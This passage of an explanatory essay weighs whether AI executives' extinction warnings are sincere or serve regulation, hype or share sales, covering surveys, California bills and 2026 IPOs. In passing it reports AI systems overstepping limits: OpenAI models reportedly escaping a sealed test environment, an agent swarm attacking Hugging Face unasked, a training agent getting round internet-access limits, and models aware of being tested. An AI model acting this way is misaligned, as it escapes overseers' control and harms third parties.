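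In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful models for six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports that more than 30,000 people signed it. Sam Altman did not, and *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) recalls his complaint that it lacked technical nuance. The extinction statement had even less nuance, but it did not call for a pause. Hendrycks told Fortune that a longer text might have buried the message and that people might have objected to small details.

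*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 people signed the statement. Center for AI Safety staff checked each signature by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Of the first 50 people on the list, 21 gave a technology company as their affiliation, and two-thirds of those worked for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic. The other 29 are mostly professors, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell.

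People without a company post can still have a stake. Bill Gates is among the 29, and so is Hendrycks, whose organisation depends on donors who worry about AI. Computer scientists may also like being told that their field matters as much as nuclear weapons. But a few signatories had a reason not to sign. Meyer asked the climate campaigner Bill McKibben why he would risk drawing attention away from his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

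The statement did not commit the chief executives who signed it to anything, and Meyer suspected that this was a large part of its appeal.

### The critics' case

The most direct accusation came from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. In October 2023 he wrote on X that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis were lobbying on a massive scale to capture AI regulation, and that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition. He was most afraid that governments would ban open models, which anyone can download and modify, as too dangerous. He argued that a few companies in California and China would then control the systems through which everyone gets information.

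Andrew Ng made a similar case to the Australian Financial Review that month. He thought two bad ideas were reinforcing each other: that AI could make people extinct, and that governments should therefore license it. A large company can pay lawyers to get a licence, but a start-up or a group of volunteers may have to give up.

This charge had some basis. On 16 May 2023 Altman had asked the US Senate for a new agency to license AI systems above a certain level of ability. He added that the rules should not burden small companies or open-source projects, but their models may improve enough to cross the threshold in a few years.

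Marc Andreessen gave the theory its most careful form in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that both Baptists and bootleggers supported bans on selling alcohol, the Baptists because they thought drink was wicked and the bootleggers because they made money selling it illegally. In Andreessen's account, the people who truly fear AI are the Baptists, and the chief executives who want the government to protect them from competition are the bootleggers. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited the American banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the biggest banks grew bigger. On this theory the Baptists have to be sincere, because nobody would listen to them otherwise, so proof that Bengio means what he says doesn't refute it.

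Other critics wanted more regulation, aimed at different problems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the March letter by listing harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and holding them accountable for the results. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained to Fast Company that Hinton had not stood up for Gebru and others when Google pushed them out. Hinton had told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Bristow and colleagues, who try to be fair to both camps, report a bitter suspicion that elites worry about extinction because it is the only AI harm likely to reach them.

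Others argued that the warnings were hype, because a company that calls its product dangerous is also calling it powerful. The historian Lee Vinsel had already coined the term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a seller's boasts and repeats them as warnings.

Several of these critics had stakes of their own. LeCun worked for Meta, which gave away the best-known open models, Ng had a fund that started AI companies, and Andreessen's firm invested in many more. Gebru and Bender had no such stakes, and their views had lost them goodwill in the industry.

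The distraction charge is the easiest to test, at least for the general public. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had some participants read headlines about AI catastrophe. The headlines made them more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, which they still considered the bigger concern. The experiments don't show whether ministers or grant-makers, who have to divide a limited budget, react the same way.

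### What AI researchers think

If the companies had made up the danger to sell their products, researchers with nothing to sell should mostly dismiss it. Katja Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has tested this by surveying people who publish at the main AI conferences. The respondent numbers below come from its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The last column gives the year by which the typical respondent thought there was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

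| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | Even chance of machines outdoing people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question than the others. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers assumed that such machines existed and estimated the chances of five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median estimate was 20% for the best outcome and 5% for the worst, for which the example was human extinction. Half of the researchers thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably wrong, and only 29% thought it was probably right. So most of them saw some danger without accepting I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky's account of how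 it would arise.

Later surveys also asked directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave this at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording.

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and 2,052 replied. After removing people they had invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had doubled to 10%, and a minority's very high estimates raised the average to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25%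 or more.

Nine in ten of the people invited did not take part, and worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Suppose they were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. Then the true share of researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance would be

(0.51 / 3) / (0.51 / 3 + 0.49) ≈ 26%

which is still far too many for a marketing invention. The bias was probably smaller than that. In the journal version of the 2023 study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for it and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. They had also kept the invitation vague about the contents. But nobody can check the opinions of people who did not answer.

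Another objection is that the headlines relied on too few respondents. In March 2023 a New York Times essay claimed that half of more than 700 experts saw at least a 10% chance of extinction. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind that claim. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who completed the survey was asked about outcomes like extinction in some form, and that four different wordings produced similar answers. Mitchell was right about the essay, but the later surveys are large enough that her point no longer matters much.

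The objection that researchers don't know is harder to answer. In the 2024 survey, the typical respondent gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every task by 2042, but that they could take over every occupation only by 2098. Those two events sound almost identical, and people who had thought hard about either probably wouldn't put them 56 years apart. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything. That is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement, but a much weaker reason to ignore the danger, because a field that can't agree whether its work is safe hasn't shown that the work is safe.

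Grace had also worried about AI since before most of her respondents entered the field, so similar surveys by other people are a useful check on her results. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47% in Grace's 2016 survey. By 2024 the figure in Grace's surveys was 72%, according to Astral Codex Ten. These questions defined safety broadly enough to include ordinary reliability, so a researcher could say yes without thinking about extinction.

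The surveys are good evidence that concern about extinction does not depend on owning an AI company. If anything, they under-represent AI company employees, because the leading labs now publish less at the conferences from which Grace draws her sample. But they provide almost no evidence about whether companies that would profit from regulation are using people who sincerely fear extinction to help them get it.

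### Why Meta rarely used the same pitch

The largest technology companies mostly played down the risk of extinction, which is not what we would expect if talking about it helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg evidently considered the subject bad for business, and he said so in private. In 2014, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he invited Elon Musk to dinner to persuade him to stop frightening people, because he did not want politicians to think that Facebook's work on AI would harm the world. In a 2016 interview, Zuckerberg called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid.

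Meta is an imperfect comparison. It earned its money from advertising and had no need to excite investors about AI. It also gave its models away, so any law against open models would clearly have hurt it. The regulatory-capture theory therefore predicts Meta's silence, because only companies with closed models would benefit from such a law.

Microsoft is a better test of the hype theory. It had invested billions in OpenAI and sold OpenAI's models to its own customers, yet its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Wired in June 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving soon. Microsoft's chief technology officer signed the extinction statement, but Nadella didn't. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, had as much to gain as almost anyone from making AI sound powerful. He was similarly unworried, and told the New Yorker that AI was no different from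 a microwave oven.

Zuckerberg later showed that a company can advertise AI's power without emphasizing its danger. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, while offering some researchers pay packages worth over $100 million. He mentioned new safety concerns, but not extinction.

OpenAI's leaders moved in the same direction as their company grew. If Anyone Builds It contrasts Altman's 2015 warning with his 2023 testimony to Congress, where he listed worries such as privacy, disinformation and cybersecurity but left out the threat to humanity. During the hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read the old warning aloud and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman didn't correct him and answered the question about jobs. He did say that his worst fear was causing significant harm to the world, and he proposed testing whether models could copy themselves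 and escape, to protect against losing control of AI. He avoided the word "extinction" at the hearing but signed the statement two weeks later.

In November 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed him, Altman said that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that it was "going to be great". Amodei also changed his emphasis. His October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is mostly about the diseases and poverty that AI might end. But he kept giving double-digit odds of catastrophe in interviews, so a company's growth alone does not seem to stop its chief executive from talking about the risk. Growth probably does make the subject more awkward, because a large company has to reassure banks, hospitals and governments.

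### Europe and California

Lobbying costs money, so it is better evidence of a company's motives than speeches. In September 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper on the EU's proposed AI Act. Time magazine obtained the paper and published it in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and the strictest rules should apply only to risky uses of it. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. In May 2023, the month he signed the extinction statement, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

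A California bill provided a clearer test in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths. The state could have sued developers who failed to comply. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and Hinton and Bengio supported it. LeCun, Ng and Andreessen's firm opposed it, partly because they thought a company that released an open model could be liable for what others did with it.

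| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it | Did not endorse it, but called it a positive step after it became law |

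Musk, who by then owned xAI, supported SB 1047. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading labs also supported it in an open letter. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

OpenAI's opposition to the bill doesn't fit easily with either side's account of its motives. The regulatory-capture theory, in which companies use fear to shut out competitors, predicts that OpenAI and Google would have welcomed the bill, though it would have exempted start-ups without $100 million to spend on a single model. But a person who believes that AI might kill everyone should not find it excessive to write a plan for preventing mass deaths. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, pointed out that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it when it arrived.

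OpenAI answered that the federal government should make the rules, because fifty sets of state laws would slow everyone down. A company that fears AI can reasonably take that position, provided it then presses for strong federal law. In March 2025 OpenAI instead asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model would be "disastrous", although he had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023.

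A defender of the capture theory could say that OpenAI wanted rules in 2023, when it was ahead, and stopped wanting them when it saw how much they would burden it. That may well be true, but it is no reason to think Altman invented his fear in 2015.

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise the alarm. It does not make anyone liable for a catastrophe. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before it became law. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic was then earning at a rate of about $5 billion a year, so one fine would have cost it

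1,000,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.02%

of annual revenue. Anthropic was also publishing most of the required documents already. Its endorsement was a cheap sign of sincerity, but such a light law would also have been a poor way of keeping competitors out.

The industry spent far more to avoid regulation than anyone spent to obtain it. In August 2025 a group of political action committees called Leading the Future announced over $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among its main backers. Meta set up separate committees, including one for California with about $20 million. Brockman was giving his own money, not OpenAI's. Seven years earlier, he had written to Musk that it wouldn't matter who won if everyone died. Someone who still believed this might have funded candidates who wanted stricter rules, or at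 least donated to neither side.

### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his own fear of AI. He compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark thought people today would find a real creature. Trump's adviser David Sacks, himself a technology investor, replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a rush of state laws that was hurting start-ups.

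Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration about many things. A week later, Amodei answered the accusation in more detail. He pointed out that SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which excludes nearly every start-up. He also said that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so it would lose money by harming them.

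Sacks could have replied that rules for large companies tend to spread to small ones, and that a company with good safety paperwork gains when every company has to produce it. He was also right that Anthropic was trying to shape the law. In June 2025 Amodei had argued in the New York Times against a plan in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the plan by 99 votes to 1. But a company can lobby for a rule because it believes in it, and Sacks offered no evidence that Anthropic's lobbying was insincere.

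The quarrel also put Anthropic on bad terms with the officials who decide which AI companies the federal government buys from. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that Sacks had championed, directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then Anthropic had made an enemy of the most important regulator, whose support it would have needed if its plan was regulatory capture.

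## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

In June 2026, people who thought the AI companies were spreading fear for gain got another reason to believe it. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft prospectus, which a company must file before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. OpenAI announced a similar filing early that month. At about the same time, both companies began warning about AI that improves itself.

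### From the June warnings to Amodei's essay

Anthropic called it plausible but uncertain that AI would come to design its own successors with little human help. It proposed a worldwide system for temporarily suspending the most advanced AI development, but only if no competitor used the pause to get ahead. According to Daily Sabah, most observers thought nobody could meet that condition soon. OpenAI predicted self-improving AI by March 2028 and treated it as a goal, though it also suggested an international body that could slow development if necessary. At the time, each company was releasing a new model every four to six weeks.

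In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. Two OpenAI models had reportedly just escaped from a sealed testing environment. The letter asked for more than the 2023 extinction statement had, but it relied on the government to act.

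Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September, and his post about leaving drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, about a million. Lichtenberg thinks the main difference was timing, because by September most Americans opposed having a data centre built near them and were ready to hear bad news about AI. He adds that people may also repeat a claim because others are repeating it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

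Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, points out that Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months, and that it was never clear from his interviews how much he knew about its inner workings. That is a fair reason to discount what he said about the company, but less reason to doubt his sincerity, since he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares about ten weeks before they began trading. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, who kept his job, added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, which a company trying to impress customers would not normally want him to say.

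Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Four days later, on 12 September, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. The second was a July incident that alarmed him, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

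He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need the government's help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
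- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive anyone or act in the world to any great extent. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he argued, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He had made a similar argument to Robert Wiblin in 2017, when he had no company and no shares to sell, which suggests he did not invent it to excuse changing his mind just before a share sale.

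### How the other leaders answered

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026, *The men building AI want us to fear it*). But neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first worry, which was about what companies do with their models before outsiders can use them.

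Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. ETV Bharat reported that he implied the industry had no need to slow down together and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. These answers partly follow the companies' interests. An agreed slowdown tends to preserve the companies' relative positions, and Amodei himself wrote that it would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Meta. But Musk's company was also behind them, and he supported the idea in a three-word statement.

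Amodei's plan would also have hurt some of Anthropic's competitors abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on a better one's answers. These measures would appeal both to someone who feared a Chinese superintelligence and to a company that sells the better model.

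The US and Chinese governments, the two that mattered most, were not receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and protect American dominance.

### The critics of 2026

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI hype, said in June that both companies' talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing". He thought they were trying to look responsible to calm a public that had already turned against AI. This differs from the older charge of hype, which was that AI companies frighten people to make their products look powerful.

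His version fits the polls. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Zvi Mowshowitz cites a poll that autumn in which nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. A chief executive who calls for slower progress therefore takes the popular side, and he may give up nothing if he makes the slowdown conditional on his rivals' agreement. However, Marcus spoke before Coxon resigned and before Anthropic committed itself to anything.

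Meredith Whittaker repeated her argument that the real danger is already here, in job losses, surveillance and the concentration of power. Lennard (2026) made a similar case in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. She thought talk of extinction was convenient for the executives whatever they believed, because it came just as Americans of all parties were turning against data centres and some schools were banning AI from classrooms.

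Talk of extinction does not seem to have distracted voters much from their other worries about AI. Mowshowitz reproduces figures from the pollster David Shor in which 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Overall attention to AI rose sharply after Coxon's post. Senators who had been hearing complaints about electricity bills now heard about extinction as well, and the two worries probably reinforced each other.

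Lennard has a better case on news coverage. Shultz describes two investigations from the same week, one into the labs' contracts with the Pentagon and the other alleging that Anthropic was building a system to monitor activists who oppose AI. He says Coxon's thread and a claimed breakthrough in mathematics overshadowed both. Anthropic benefited from this, though nobody has shown that it planned it, and Coxon was attacking the company at the time.

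Other critics wanted a slowdown but did not believe the labs wanted one. The campaign group Stop AI called the labs' commitments empty words. Shultz, who distrusts Anthropic's leaders, also complained that people in the industry discussed the odds of an apocalypse as calmly as gamblers. Samrat X and Sharma proposed that the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone, a position that most of the debate had left out.

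### Scott Alexander's three arguments

In October, Scott Alexander answered the sceptics on Astral Codex Ten. He argued that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first, he relied on the latest survey of AI researchers, on Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and on people who had left the labs to raise the alarm. The survey is his best evidence. He was a little careless in saying that Hinton was not affiliated with a major AI company, because Hinton had worked at Google for about ten years before resigning in 2023. That hardly helps the sceptics, since Hinton resigned so that he could speak freely. Former employees are also good evidence of sincerity, because many gave up money, but they are not very independent, because they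 learned to think about the danger among colleagues who already feared it.

Mowshowitz writes that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, mostly through social pressure, and that a company running a fear campaign would do the opposite. But many companies want the chief executive to deliver sensitive messages and everyone else to keep quiet. The staff's silence is therefore stronger evidence against a plan to spread as much fear as possible than against a plan to spread a controlled amount.

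This evidence doesn't show why the companies repeat the warnings. If anything, support from independent experts makes the warnings more useful to a company that wants to exploit them, which was Marc Andreessen's point about Baptists and bootleggers.

The founders' early writings show that Alexander's second argument is mostly right, but he overstates it in places. He dates Musk's first public warning to 2014, "before he had any business ventures in AI", although Musk had already invested in DeepMind. He also cites Amodei's 2013 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Amodei was the optimist in it.

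Amodei's own account claims less than Alexander's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the month Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) wrote that he had worked on AI's risks since "as early as 2016". He did not mention the 2013 debate, which would have been his best evidence that his fears were older than his career. He may have left it out to avoid reminding investors of effective altruism.

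None of this answers the objection that the founders may have believed in the danger first and found a use for it later. A reader who commented on *AI risk was not invented by AI CEOs to hype their companies* developed this objection more carefully than most published critics. The reader argued that if talking about the risk only harmed the industry, most chief executives would avoid it, yet the heads of the three big labs all bring it up. Talking about the risk also implies that AI will be important enough to justify the investment, without sounding like a boast. The reader allowed that other things could explain this, such as the kind of person who starts an AI company or the need to hire people who are worried. Executives like Satya Nadella and Jensen Huang had just as much to sell but stayed silent, which suggests that these other explanations matter a good deal.

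### Did the warnings pay?

Alexander's third argument depends on what a company could have expected to gain. The warnings and the share sale overlapped for almost six months.

| 2026 | Warnings and restraint | Share sales |
|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic and OpenAI warn about self-improving AI | Both announce confidential filings |
| July | More than 1,100 employees sign the letter on pacing | |
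| September | Coxon resigns; Amodei publishes his essay; OpenAI holds back a model | Reporters see Anthropic's draft prospectus; Altman signals that OpenAI will not list its shares for now |
| October | | Anthropic publishes its prospectus |
| November | Amodei proposes principles for a law | Anthropic's shares begin trading on the 19th |

The warnings hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which is evidence against the view that they were meant to help sell shares. Big Technology argued in September that the warnings could dent both companies' plans to sell shares, and that as marketing they would be "a massive failure". AI stocks fell in the days after Amodei's essay. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a Labour MP in Britain proposed banning "out-of-control" development. OpenAI had as much reason as Anthropic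 to want a successful sale, but it postponed its own, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) linked the delay to mounting safety risks.

The warnings may also hurt the companies in court, because a company that has spent years describing the danger will find it hard to deny that it knew. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

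But Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that this beat the previous record, the $75 billion that Musk's SpaceX raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, on a day when American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Employees could sell a tenth of their shares that day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), so some signers of the July letter may have become rich in November.

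The result rules out the strongest version of Alexander's point, that the warnings were bound to ruin the company. It doesn't show that they helped, because nobody can know what the shares would have fetched if Amodei had kept quiet. Anthropic's revenue rose thirteenfold, from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same period of 2026, which is enough to excite investors on its own. The investment analyst Trevor Noren told the Los Angeles Times that the more immediate worry for shareholders was whether misbehaving models would stop the company from growing.

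The warnings did bring Anthropic influence over the rules. In the autumn, a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #191*, describes it as similar to another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, but weaker, and says that Anthropic's first attempts to explain itself made things worse. This is about the closest thing in the record of 2026 to the regulatory capture that critics allege, but a company that wanted to crush small competitors with heavy rules would have written a stronger bill. The weaker bill suggests that Anthropic expected some law to pass and wanted one it could accept.

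Companies can adopt a plan even if it is foolish. They often run advertisements that drive customers away, and in June nobody could have known that a resignation letter would reach 100 million people. Alexander's argument is strong against the idea that executives agreed to spread terror for profit. It is weaker against the looser claim that they tended to talk about danger when that was useful, and it does not address Marcus's theory, because wanting to look responsible was not foolish when most Americans wanted AI to slow down.

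### What Anthropic told investors

Under American law, investors can sue a company, its directors and the banks that sell its shares if the prospectus contains a false statement or leaves out something important. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and raised the question of how lawyers would word it. The State of AI, a small website, argued that Anthropic had risked unusually little by talking about extinction until it had to do so in a document its directors signed.

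In the draft IPO filing that reporters saw in September, Anthropic warned of "existential risks to humanity". Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, counted about 80 pages of risks among the 261 pages of the main text, or 31%. SpaceX's prospectus had about 38 pages of risks out of 277, or 14%, although SpaceX owns an AI company whose founder also warns of extinction. The version Anthropic published in late October had 93 pages of risks and included the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Many of those pages cover ordinary problems such as hackers and lawsuits, and long lists of risks are normal in IPO filings.

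Anthropic's warning to investors about extinction is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because investors can sue much more easily over a risk a company left out than over one it exaggerated. Amodei had publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10–25%, so Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have omitted extinction, whatever they thought of the risk themselves.

How much a company dwells on a risk in its share filing reveals more than whether it lists the risk. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the published version, Zvi Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as routine, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He complained that it played down the danger quite a lot. Critics who think AI companies warn of extinction to attract investors have to explain why Anthropic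 said so little about the risk when it was selling $81 billion of shares.

Anthropic also made more specific admissions, which were probably less welcome to buyers. It wrote that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. It said that its models might be aware of being tested, which significantly limits how well it can judge their safety. It also said that it did not know whether its spending on safety would pay off.

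The prospectus also contains good evidence for those who say the labs are not serious about slowing down. Anthropic told investors that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was part of staying at the frontier. Mowshowitz reads the company's core business plan as having AI build better AI, and thinks it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Amodei had said in September that companies should pursue this process of AI building better AI "very carefully, if at all".

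### What the companies did

OpenAI took the most visible steps. It wrote in *Path to Astra* that in August it paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. On 20 September an agent in training got round the limits on its internet access. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models use tools. Days later it shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that had done badly in safety tests.

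These decisions delayed OpenAI in a race where weeks matter. But they followed failures that were already public or soon would be, and airlines also ground aircraft after accidents without fearing human extinction. OpenAI had a commercial reason to pause too, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is a poor product. The pauses show that OpenAI takes its models' misbehaviour seriously, but they are only modest evidence that its leaders fear extinction. They may also have been short, since by late October Mowshowitz was already waiting for OpenAI's next version, 6.2.

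Anthropic released a new version of Opus, one of its most capable models, ten days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. The release didn't break a promise, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting, but it showed how little pacing required. Anthropic had also disclosed that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. In his essay, Amodei wrote of devoting "a substantial fraction" of the company's efforts to studying, addressing and publicising the risks. Few readers would have taken that to mean 6%, though computing power is only one measure of effort and some safety work needs little of it.

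Anthropic kept its one firm commitment. Amodei wrote in November that outside evaluators had begun work there. Whether they can restrain the company depends on what they are free to publish and what happens when they object. Letting them in is still a real concession, since daily outside scrutiny would be risky for a company that only wanted to appear safe.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. That makes it hard to explain as regulatory capture, because a non-binding promise doesn't keep competitors out. It fits better with the suspicion that the companies wanted to look responsible, and it may have made a binding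 law seem less urgent.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. On the day of Anthropic's listing he went further, promising to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release each system, regardless of business or political pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*).

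That promise is hard to reconcile with the prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic said there that, beyond admitting evaluators, it would pace itself only if the rest of the industry did too. The promise also resembles the pledge to pause that the company had removed from its safety policy in February. It is consistent with the prospectus if Amodei meant only that he would finish testing each model before releasing it, which is a much smaller commitment than slowing frontier development.

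Some of Anthropic's allies doubt that it should stop alone. Alexander, who supports a worldwide pause, later argued against telling worried companies and employees to quit the race regardless of what their rivals do. He thinks a global agreement will probably fail, and that people will then be safer if those still building AI care about alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, replied that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop. Since they disagree about what someone who fears AI should do, Anthropic's refusal to stop doesn't prove that its leaders aren't afraid of it.

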